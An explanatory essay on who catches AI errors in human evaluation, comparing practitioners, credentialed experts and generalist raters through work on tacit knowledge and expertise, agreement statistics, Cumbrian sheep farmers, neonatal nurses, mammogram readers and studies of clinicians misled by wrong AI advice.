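# Practitioners, credentialed experts and generalist raters: who catches which AI errors

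## Knowledge from practice, credentials, and how error catching is measured

In human evaluation of AI output, people read what an AI system has produced and judge whether it is correct, safe or useful. Developers use these judgments to train models and to decide whether a model is fit for release. Hospitals, translation agencies and software teams use them to decide how far to trust a tool. Much of the work is finding model errors, and the people who do it are chosen for different reasons.

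Practitioners regularly do the work in question, whatever their formal qualifications. Teams choose credentialed experts for their degree, licence, title or publication record. Generalist raters, such as crowdworkers, have no special training or work experience in the subject, but they are available and may be careful. Many teams also use a machine grader, a language model that scores or gives a verdict on another model's output, usually using a rubric (a written list of criteria).

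The human groups overlap. A practicing surgeon is both a credentialed expert and a practitioner. A retired professor of surgery still has the credentials but no longer practices, and a crowdworker who rates chatbot answers may also be a nurse. This makes comparisons between the groups hard to interpret. If surgeons catch more errors than crowdworkers, the reason may be their years of operating, their medical degrees, or better pay and more time.

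### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The main reason to expect practitioners to contribute something distinctive is that practice teaches things no textbook contains. Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of this tacit knowledge, which a person uses in doing a task but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used the example of recognizing a familiar face. Almost anyone can pick out a friend at a glance, yet any description they gave would fit millions of other people. British police at the time asked witnesses to assemble a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 eyes, lips, chins and other features, but used the composite as only one clue.

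Polanyi bases his explanation on the difference between attending to something and relying on it. Someone who recognises a face attends to the whole and relies on the features, and cannot attend to a feature while relying on it. He thought diagnosis works the same way. A textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but a student cannot use the list before learning to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist likewise needs years of professional practice to place new specimens among the 800,000 insect species then known.

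Tacit knowledge can still be partly put into words. Polanyi allowed that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that taking a whole apart deepens a person's understanding of it if they then put the parts back together. But he thought such analysis was always incomplete, and that a teacher's instructions leave a gap the pupil has to close alone. A rubric from an experienced radiographer would likewise contain some of what she knows, and researchers would need to measure how much.

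He also remarked that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how balancing works and still ride without trouble. Similarly, a practitioner may be right to flag an error but give the wrong reason, so a team that discards every flag with a weak explanation will probably miss some real errors.

### Doing the work, talking about it, and holding the certificate

Checking someone else's work differs from doing it, and two Cardiff University sociologists, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, introduced terms for the difference. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) defined contributory expertise as enough to contribute to a field, and interactional expertise as enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people in it and analyse what they do. For example, a journalist who has spent fifteen years among surgeons may have interactional expertise in surgery but lack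 a surgeon's contributory expertise, and so be unable to tie a suture.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, added that everyone who can do the work also has interactional expertise, since fluency in the language of a craft guides people as they learn the craft. They also made the bolder claim that, although conversation cannot teach anyone the practice itself, it can give them an understanding of it as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments.

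If that is right, a team that wants people to catch errors does not have to choose people who do the work themselves. Collins tested the idea on himself. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists, who look for ripples in spacetime, in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent about ten years in close contact with them, though he could not do a calculation or help build a detector. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests. In the first, a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist, and nine more physicists read the answers with the names removed. Seven could not tell which answers were whose, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

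Around 2015, when he had less contact with the field, he ran a larger test with eight new questions. Several kinds of people answered the questions, and several kinds marked each answer from 1 (does not know the physics) to 4 (knows it), so the top score was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
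|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins within two points of their own colleagues. They rated the astronomers and astrophysicists eight points below those colleagues and not far above the social scientists, so being a professional physicist in a neighbouring specialty helped very little here.

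The two social scientists with no connection to the field gave every group marks between 17 and 20, so they could not tell the specialists from anyone else. Collins later asked two physicists from other specialties, theoretical optics and particle physics, to mark the same answers. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19. The other gave marks from 17 to 19 that looked close to random.

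None of these numbers comes from more than four people. The first test was also fairly easy, since Collins and Evans acknowledge that the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited out obvious signs of style. Ten years of attending conferences is not a practical requirement for recruiting raters, and a crowdworker who has read a set of guidelines has nothing like that experience. Still, Collins judged the field fairly well with neither the practice nor the degree, which is enough to show that good judgement, practice and credentials don't always go together.

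*Expertise and Society*, an essay on a philosophy blog, disputes the scheme's assumption that doing a thing well brings the ability to talk about it well. A concert pianist may speak competently about music, but her playing doesn't guarantee it. If so, some excellent practitioners will make poor raters, since rating usually requires them to say what is wrong. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that the typology makes sense where one specialty is unquestionably the relevant one, but less sense where several compete. Several compete in judging a chatbot's medical advice, on which a physician, a pharmacist and a patient might all have something to say. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, concede that they still cannot place peer reviewers, who mostly read and talk but plainly contribute to a field. People who check AI output are hard to place for much the same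 reason.

Credentials do not always match expertise. Collins and Evans call people with real specialist skill but no certificate "experience-based experts", such as the sheep farmers who knew how their flocks lived on contaminated hills. They also argue that scientists who speak outside their own specialism have no more technical authority than other citizens. Experience is not a sufficient test either, since decades of lying in bed take no skill, and drawing up astrological charts takes plenty but settles no technical question. According to the reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), the pair's later book argues that credentials leave out uncertified experts, a track record leaves out people who are new to a debate, and experience is the best available outward sign of expertise but does not guarantee competence.

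### Counting errors and counting agreement

Suppose a batch of AI answers contains 20 real errors, and a rater raises 25 flags, of which 15 point to real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the rater finds: 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of the flags that are real errors: 15 of 25, or 60%. A rater can push recall to 100% by flagging everything, at a ruinous cost in precision, so researchers often report F1, which combines the two:

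F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.67. It gives a missed error and a false alarm equal weight, though a hospital would seldom consider them equally bad.

Calculating any of these numbers requires a list of the real errors. Many studies have no such list and instead report inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same judgment. For example, if two raters check 100 answers, they might both flag the same 10, each flag 10 more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 70. They agree on 80 answers, so raw agreement is 80%.

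That sounds respectable until one works out how often they would agree by luck. Each rater flags 20% of the answers. If they flagged at random at that rate, both would flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the answers and both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes 68% agreement from chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

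A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On the commonly used Landis and Koch scale, 0.375 is "fair". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* applies this scale to readings of shoulder fractures and notes that the bands are arbitrary.

The drop from 80% to 0.375 is largely because flags are rare. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain that when positive findings are uncommon, agreement on negative findings makes up most of the total, and they give a separate formula for each. Those formulas show that A and B agree on 87.5% of passes but only 50% of flags. The result also depends on how chance is defined. The same data give 0.6 if chance means tossing a fair coin for each answer instead of flagging at the rater's own rate. Krippendorff's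 alpha, which assumes a single flagging rate for all raters and corrects for small samples, gives 0.378. It is popular in annotation work because it can also handle missing judgments.

When raters give scores on a scale, researchers tend to measure their agreement with the intraclass correlation. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or noise. Its versions differ in how they treat a rater who is uniformly generous. Suppose A scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and B scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The consistency version gives 1, because the two sets of scores rise in step. The absolute-agreement version gives 0.83, because B always scores a point higher. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest computing the versions side by side, since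 a gap between the consistency and absolute-agreement values is a sign of systematic bias. Under Koo and Li's guideline, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies, values below 0.5 are poor, up to 0.75 moderate, up to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. A low value can also mean that the answers differed little in quality.

Agreement figures don't show which rater is right. In the next table, A and B raise the same flags as before, so kappa is 0.375 in every row. The rows differ only in which answers are actually wrong.

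| Which answers are really wrong | A's recall and precision | B's recall and precision | Errors the pair finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 that either rater flagged | 67%, 100% | 67%, 100% | 30 of 30 |
| Only the 10 that both flagged | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Only the 20 that A flagged | 100%, 100% | 50%, 50% | 20 of 20 |
| 20 of the 70 that neither flagged | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0 of 20 |

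The bottom row is the most worrying because raters with the same training may share a blind spot and still agree closely. Expert status does not rule this out. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, argues that a genuine expert can be wrong, and that two experts can disagree strongly without either being less of an expert.

In the top row, A and B each catch 20 of the 30 errors, a recall of 67%. They overlap on 10, so together they catch all 30. If B had flagged the same 20 answers as A, B's recall would still be 67% and kappa would rise to 1, but the pair would find only 20 errors. A team that hires two raters for their high agreement may be paying both to find the same errors, so methods for combining raters have to take the overlap into account.

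### Who decides what counts as an error

Recall and precision are scored against a reference standard, the set of judgments that researchers treat as correct. Another group of raters often supplies that standard, and a group whose own judgments define the errors scores well by construction. Suppose raters A and B flag the same number of items, and half of each rater's flags match the other's. If A's flags are the standard, A has perfect recall and precision while B gets 50% on both, and the scores are reversed if B's flags are the standard. F1 between them is 0.5 either way, and so is their agreement on flags, because F1 and the proportion of positive agreement are the same formula, as Vanbelle and colleagues point out. An F1 score against another person's judgments therefore measures agreement with that person, although the name suggests accuracy.

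Real studies are rarely so crude. A panel of senior physicians might vote on which errors the AI made, and researchers then score other physicians, nurses and crowdworkers against that list. This is still biased, though less so, because the other physicians share the panel's training and habits, including any mistaken ones. An error that only nurses notice will not be on the list, so a nurse who correctly flags it gets a lower precision score.

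In Collins's second test, the specialists gave their colleagues' answers 27 marks and Collins's 25, while Collins gave his own answers 28 and the specialists' 23. He attributes part of the gap to people's natural faith in their own answers. But he had also been sure that the physicists were wrong about why a future detector should sit underground. The marks alone could not have shown that his own answer was out of date. After many inquiries, he found that his answer, about shifts in gravity from wind and air density, had been correct a decade earlier, but the field had since come to regard tiny seismic ripples in the earth's surface as the serious problem.

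The best remedy, where it exists, is evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, such as a biopsy result or a program crash. Researchers can also seed errors on purpose, so that they know what raters should flag. This makes recall easy to measure, but the test covers only the kinds of error that the person planting them could think of. If that person has never done the work, the test may leave out errors that only practice reveals.

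The wording of a task sometimes determines whose expertise counts before anyone rates anything. Collins and colleagues call this step technical formulation, the decision about which kinds of expertise a problem calls for. If a team defines a medical chatbot's errors as departures from published guidelines, it favours the physicians who know those guidelines, and a patient's complaint that the advice was impossible to follow at home counts as a false alarm.

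Machine graders have the same problem. Developers commonly validate them by measuring their agreement with human raters, so a grader that closely matches a panel of generalists will tend to miss the same errors the panel misses. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the panel was right.

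## Sheep farmers and intensive-care nurses who saw what the official account missed

The sheep farmers whom Collins and Evans count as experts without certificates kept their flocks on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain brought down radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on long interviews with them to argue that they saw faults in the official response that government scientists had missed. But other scientists, not the farmers, found the government scientists' most serious error, which was about soil.

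### The prediction that failed

The rain fell in May, and scientists and political leaders at first dismissed its effects as negligible. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several upland areas. Scientists said radioactivity in the lambs would drop below the official limit within about three weeks. The farmers could manage a short ban, because hardly any hill lambs are ready to sell before late August. But after three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely. In Cumbria it covered about 500 farms at first and 150 by September. Those 150 were still restricted when Wynne wrote.

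The forecast was based on observations of alkaline clay. Clay binds caesium chemically, so plant roots cannot take it up, and the lambs should have swallowed only what landed on the grass. The open hills, or fells, have acid, peaty soil. Caesium stays mobile in peat, so it kept passing from the soil into the grass and then into the lambs. Scientists had studied peat only for physical properties such as erosion, and they unknowingly applied the clay result to it.

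They also kept advising farmers to hold on to their lambs, saying the level was bound to fall soon. Farmers who followed this advice disrupted their whole breeding cycle, and some lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

Scientists identified the soil problem over the next two years, as they investigated why contamination stayed high. Nothing in Wynne's account suggests that the farmers had diagnosed it. Some ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they had known at the time and had warned the government, but that physical scientists' habits of thought dominated the official advice. Wynne calls the question of who knew what "extremely complex". If the ecologists are right, the people who caught the biggest error were also credentialed experts, but in a different discipline from the official advisers.

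### What the farmers caught

The farmers' own objections were about sheep, grass and the running of a hill farm. The clearest example concerns an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it on hillside plots at several concentrations and fenced sheep in on each plot, to compare them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers said that the sheep were used to roaming open fells, without fences even between farms, and that penning them in would make them lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored this, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given. This is the best evidence in the study because the farmers made a specific prediction that proved correct.

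Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys. Hill farms have so little valley grass that, as one farmer put it, it would "be reduced to a desert in days", and the damage would also affect the next year's lambs. Another official expected contamination to fall once the sheep were eating bought-in feed, such as straw. The farmer who recalled this had never heard of a sheep eating straw.

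Some of the farmers' observations were about measurement. One said that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radiation test one day, but the number fell to three when the man doing the monitoring tested them again. The farmer explained that the counter has to stay against the animal's backside and sheep jump about a bit, so he could doubt a single reading without knowing any physics.

The farmers' views about where the caesium had come from were less well supported. Many suspected Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills and the authorities had kept much of the story secret. The 150 farms formed a crescent almost centred on the plant. Scientists replied that the caesium had a Chernobyl "fingerprint". In fresh fallout the intensity of caesium-137 is about twice that of caesium-134, but caesium-134 decays much faster, so in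 older material from Sellafield the ratio is about ten to one. For at least a year the scientists presented this distinction as clear-cut. Later they admitted that only about half of the caesium they had observed came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

The farmers were right that some of the contamination was older than officials had allowed, but that falls far short of showing that Sellafield was the main source. Their reasons were also mixed. Some pointed to the maps, one to the way steam from the cooling towers hit the fells, and many simply remembered how the authorities had behaved in 1957. That behaviour was a fair reason to doubt official assurances, but it was little evidence of where the contamination came from.

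Hardly any of this reached the people in charge. Farmers learn hill farming by word of mouth and apprenticeship, and Wynne argues that officials recognised only knowledge that came in documents and standard measures. The farmers also would not voice their suspicions of Sellafield to journalists, partly because relatives and neighbours worked there. "We can't argue with them, but you can think your own ideas," one said. A team that waits for practitioners to volunteer objections may hear only the ones they feel safe raising.

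### Specialists, or people with a different question

Wynne described the farmers as laypeople, though he stressed how specialised their knowledge was. Collins and Evans re-examined his study and argued that officials should have listened to the farmers because of their contributory expertise in hill sheep, rather than because they were members of the public. This gives the farmers a stronger but narrower claim to be heard, which covers fencing and fodder but gives them no special authority on soil chemistry or isotope ratios. Collins and Evans say their theory sometimes supports more public involvement in technical decisions and sometimes less, and in this case it arguably does both.

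In a reply to another critic, Wynne (2008) lists Collins and Evans among several authors who share "important misconceptions" of his work. He asks whether the dispute is about expertise at all, or about people's concerns and what an issue means to them. His original paper already leaned towards the second view, explaining the farmers' distrust by the threat they felt to their identity as a specialist community. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a book review in Times Higher Education, accepts that the scientists ignored good advice but is sceptical of the talk about identity.

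The dispute affects what anyone recruiting raters should ask them. If Collins and Evans are right, practitioners mainly supply facts that other experts lack. If Wynne is right, they may also object that the experts are working on the wrong question. The officials wanted to know when caesium would fall below a limit, but a farmer had to get a flock through to the following spring.

### Drawing out what nurses notice

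Unlike the farmers, neonatal intensive-care nurses have formal qualifications, but in the early 1990s much of what they knew about sick infants was missing from the textbooks. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter set out to collect this knowledge in a study published in 1993. The abstract of their research grant, on Grantome, describes nurses' experience of critical decisions as important but hard to get at or communicate.

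Their tool was the critical decision method, an interview technique that Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor had published in 1989. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, describes how it worked in a sister study of necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the infants who develop it:

1. The nurse recalls one real incident in which she suspected the disease and turned out to be right.
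2. She and the interviewer build a timeline of what happened.
3. The interviewer goes back along the timeline and asks what she noticed, thought and suspected at each point.
4. Analysts divide the transcript wherever her assessment of the infant changed, code what she noticed and did, and compare the results across incidents.

Starting from one incident helps because general questions tend to get general answers. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019), a review, reports that medical experts typically leave out about 70% of the decisions a procedure requires when they explain it to novices. Surgeons who taught with the help of this family of methods described 22% more steps on average than surgeons who taught unprompted, so the methods recover some of what experts omit, but probably not all of it.

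According to the same review, 36% of the cues that Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's nurses had used to correctly recognise early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. They included "sick eyes", poor muscle tone and swelling from fluid, and educators later added such cues to textbooks and training. Because the 36% comes from comparing nurses with written sources, it doesn't measure what nurses catch and doctors miss. A doctor at the same bedside might also have noticed the patient's eyes but never written it down.

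Militello found that the textbooks listed the common signs of necrotising enterocolitis, but often without separating early signs from late ones. Almost every early sign also appears at some point in infants who do not have the disease, so a nurse working from the list would raise many false alarms. Experienced nurses first checked the infant's chart for an explanation of the signs, then judged them by how they combined.

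| What the nurse sees | Examples | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs | Swelling belly, milk left in the stomach, traces of blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and watches for more |
| Two or more early bowel signs, with signs of infection | The same, plus a change in colour or activity, or more pauses in breathing | Usually tells a doctor or charge nurse, so that they can stop feeds and examine the infant |
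| Any late bowel sign | Hard or discoloured belly, no bowel sounds, obvious blood in the stool | Calls the doctor immediately |

Two analysts separately coded 24 of the 117 changes of assessment in Militello's interviews. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.81 for the cues and for the nurse's level of concern, but only 0.50 for her actions. The data on what nurses noticed are therefore more reliable than the data on what they did.

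Militello's study also comes closer than most to separating practice from credentials, because everyone in it was a nurse. Fourteen had worked in neonatal intensive care for at least five years, and their managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had one to three years of experience. To Militello's surprise, the two groups used much the same strategies, perhaps because two years of nursing is long enough to learn them. With only five nurses in the less experienced group, the study can't settle this. The 2019 review cites later interviews about sepsis in children, in which experts described testing hypotheses and seeing patients defy their expectations more often than novices did.

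Knowledge gathered this way seems to transfer, at least in part. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) reports that sepsis training for paediatricians, based on interviews of this kind, improved recognition of the disease and patient outcomes. Militello helped develop the training, so she is judging her own work.

### Using nurses' concern without asking for reasons

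A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on that patient more often, even if she can't say why. CONCERN, a machine-learning early warning system for hospitals, monitors for this change in behaviour. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, a paper on the reasoning behind the system, notes that nurses record their worries in scattered parts of the electronic record, such as chart comments, where colleagues rarely look. With paper records, a nurse could flag a worry by putting a coloured sheet at the front of the folder, but the electronic record had no good equivalent.

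The system calculates a new risk score every hour from how often and when nurses assess a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. In a summary of the trial for the website JournalFeed, Liu adds that the system also uses the content of nurses' notes and shows clinicians a green, yellow or red category.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested CONCERN in a cluster-randomised trial, which assigned whole hospital units to the system or to usual care. The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed deaths in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and readmissions within 30 days as outcomes. The trial covered 74 units in two health systems and 60,893 hospital encounters. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of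 patients died in hospital in the CONCERN units, compared with 0.95% in the usual-care units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter in the CONCERN units.

The trial's headline figure is a 35.6% reduction in deaths, smaller than the 42% gap between those two percentages. Liu specifies that the 35.6% refers to instantaneous risk, the risk at any given moment for a patient still in hospital. Patients in the CONCERN units went home sooner, so they had less time in which to die there, and that probably accounts for some of the difference.

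These are large effects for a system that mostly monitors record-keeping. But the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' judgment and how much from having an extra alarm. A direct test would compare CONCERN with a warning system based on vital signs. NEJM Journal Watch describes the results of those systems as mixed, which gives some support to the value of the nurses' judgment, but those results come from different trials in different hospitals.

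### Cases chosen because the practitioners were right

The farmers and the neonatal nurses became famous because they were right, whereas the CONCERN trial counted patients whether or not the nurses' worry about them was justified. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* observes that researchers had repeatedly concluded that local knowledge was more sensitive to local realities than the experts' account, and that these cases had become "favored sites" for study. Researchers would be less likely to write a paper about a village that rejected sound advice for bad reasons. Even for Cumbria, Wynne gives no tally of the farmers' objections, so nobody can work out what share were correct.

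Selection in the nurse interviews starts with the opening question, which asks for a hunch that proved right. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 infants develop sepsis, and that nurses notice sick eyes in 18 of them but also in 90 of the 980 who are well. Recall is 90%, but precision is only about 17%, because just 18 of the 108 infants with sick eyes develop sepsis. An interviewer who asks only about correct hunches hears about the 18 and may conclude that sick eyes nearly prove sepsis.

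Militello partly corrected for this by also asking each nurse for a hunch that was wrong and a case where she had missed the early signs or suspected something else. But the nurses still chose which incidents to recall, and the published framework includes no false-alarm rate for any of the signs. Both cases show that practitioners can catch errors that official experts and textbooks miss. To find out how often they do, researchers would have to give practitioners and other experts the same items, including many with nothing wrong, and score everyone against an outcome that neither group decides.

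## Radiographers, radiologists and other doctors reading images

Breast screening in England comes close to that test. Two professions read the same kind of X-ray under the same rules, most of the images show nothing wrong, and biopsies show which suspected cancers are real.

The programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years, and two people read each mammogram. If both find it suspicious, the woman comes back for further tests. If only one does, a third reader or a group discussion usually decides. Screening staff call bringing a woman back "recall", but "call-back" avoids confusion with a rater's recall.

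Some of the readers are radiologists, physicians who specialise in medical images. Others are radiographers, whose traditional job is to take the images and who don't need a medical degree. Before radiographers can read mammograms, they must complete a university-accredited course in interpreting them, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), a study of the same programme. Both professions follow the same protocols and the same guideline of reading 5,000 mammograms a year, although 42% of readers fell short of it. They also share quality standards and can take part in an external assessment scheme called PERFORMS, according to *Trained Radiographers May Be a Solution for the Radiologist Shortage* (2022), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Both also get feedback from a national database that compiles each reader's record of call-backs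 and cancers. The main remaining difference is the radiologists' medical degree and the broad radiology training that follows it.

*Performance of radiologists and radiographers in double reading mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared 224 radiologists with 177 radiographers, who between them read 1,404,395 mammograms in the year to March 2016. The figures cover only their decisions as first reader, which matters because in many centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision.

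| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women called back | Share of call-backs with cancer (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 7.84 | 5.0% | 17.1% |
| Radiographers | 7.53 | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| Either profession, 5 years' reading or less | 7.71 | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| Either profession, more than 10 years' reading | 7.75 | 4.8% | 17.5% |

None of the differences between the professions was statistically significant. A typical radiologist would raise about 42 false alarms per 1,000 women, and a typical radiographer about 44.

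This is strong evidence that the two groups perform similarly, but it doesn't prove they are equal. The gap in cancers found had a p-value of 0.08, and if it is real, radiographers miss about one cancer in 25 that radiologists would have found. The study also included only readers who took part in PERFORMS and agreed to share their records, so some weaker readers may be missing. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* covers more people than Chen's study, with 759 readers and 6.1 million women, though the two share a year of data. It reports no significant difference between radiologists and ordinary radiographer readers on any of these measures. Consultant radiographers, who also lead assessments with ultrasound and biopsies, found as many cancers as radiologists but called more women back, perhaps because the extra responsibility made them cautious.

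Neither study directly measures recall (the share of cancers caught), because the figures leave out cancers that both readers missed. Equal detection rates imply equal recall only if both professions read images from similar groups of women. The mix of women can matter a good deal. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, another analysis of the English programme, first readers called back 9.6% of women at their first screening but 3.9% at later ones.

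Two groups can also find the same number of cancers without finding the same ones. RSNA illustrates this with a 3 mm tumour that a radiologist missed and a radiographer caught, and a cancerous patch of calcium specks that a radiographer missed and a radiologist caught. Two examples cannot show whether the professions tend to miss different cancers. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* describes better evidence from a 2012 study by Bennett and colleagues. In its pilot units, two radiographers could settle some cases without a radiologist if they agreed. Call-backs rose, but there was no evidence that cancer detection changed. If radiologists routinely caught cancers that radiographers overlook, the radiographer-only pairs should have found fewer.

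Years of reading made a clearer difference than profession. Readers with more than ten years' experience found as many cancers as newer readers while calling back about 17% fewer women. Precision also rose with volume, from 12.9% for someone reading 2,000 mammograms a year to 19.9% for someone reading 15,000, with no change in cancers found. Readers who had only become more reluctant to call women back would have missed more cancers, so the experienced readers do seem better at recognising harmless marks. But practice may not be the only cause, since centres may give more work to readers who were already good.

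### Wrong advice from a machine

Someone checking AI output usually sees the AI's answer, unlike the first reader of a mammogram in these studies. This creates a risk of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting evidence against it. A checker may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or accept a wrong answer they would have rejected on their own.

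In an early experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether specialists are better at resisting wrong advice. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

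Among the radiologists, 28% rejected the wrong advice both times, compared with 17% of the other doctors. Another 28% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Nobody read these X-rays without advice, so some of the gap may reflect that radiologists are more skilled at reading X-rays, not that they are less swayed by advice.

The radiologists also rated advice lower when they thought an AI had written it, but the AI label did not significantly affect their diagnoses. A rater who sounds sceptical of AI may therefore still be easy to mislead.

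Experience within a specialty seems to help more. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, readers at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced readers 25%, and even very experienced readers only 46%.

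Researchers can also measure how far advice moves people who have already made a judgment:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's help. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's figure of 60% and settles on 50% has given the two figures equal weight. In a statistical model based on this kind of weighting, the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%. Experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. The AI improved accuracy overall, so relying on it less helps only when it is wrong.

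Unlike these older tools, language models give fluent arguments for their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The advice on the other three cases had no added errors, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. About 70% of participants chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

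The form of the advice also affects how often radiologists repeat an AI's errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 25 to 31% of cases if they saw a single diagnosis, 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 63 to 80% if they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. The list may have looked complete and discouraged them from thinking of other diagnoses.

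Citations may be riskier still. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians with CORA, a system that answers medical questions and shows the passages it relied on. The physicians answered alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could then change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, and the outcome depended heavily on the citations:

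| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| None supported CORA's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Physicians who were already unsure of their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's answer.

All three trials used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they provide little evidence of how often doctors get wrong advice now. They also don't establish how much experience protects doctors against it. Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar effects on accuracy for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field, but they measured these effects across all cases, not just those where GPT-4 was wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes 28 physicians at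 four levels of seniority. The blood specialists did clearly better than the others when working alone on five cases, but no significant difference remained once everyone had seen the model's suggestions.

Seven people at each level are too few to prove that the gap had closed, but the result is still a reason to record an experienced checker's own judgment before showing them the AI's. This doesn't remove the bias, since CORA's users had also answered first, but it leaves a record of when a checker abandoned a right answer.

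### Where experience turns into skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein, a psychologist who helped develop the interview method used with the neonatal nurses, studied professionals whose hunches were good. Despite their opposite views of intuition, Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person needs long practice in it with quick, unambiguous feedback. They thought medicine and firefighting were fairly regular in this sense, but that the future prices of individual stocks were effectively unpredictable.

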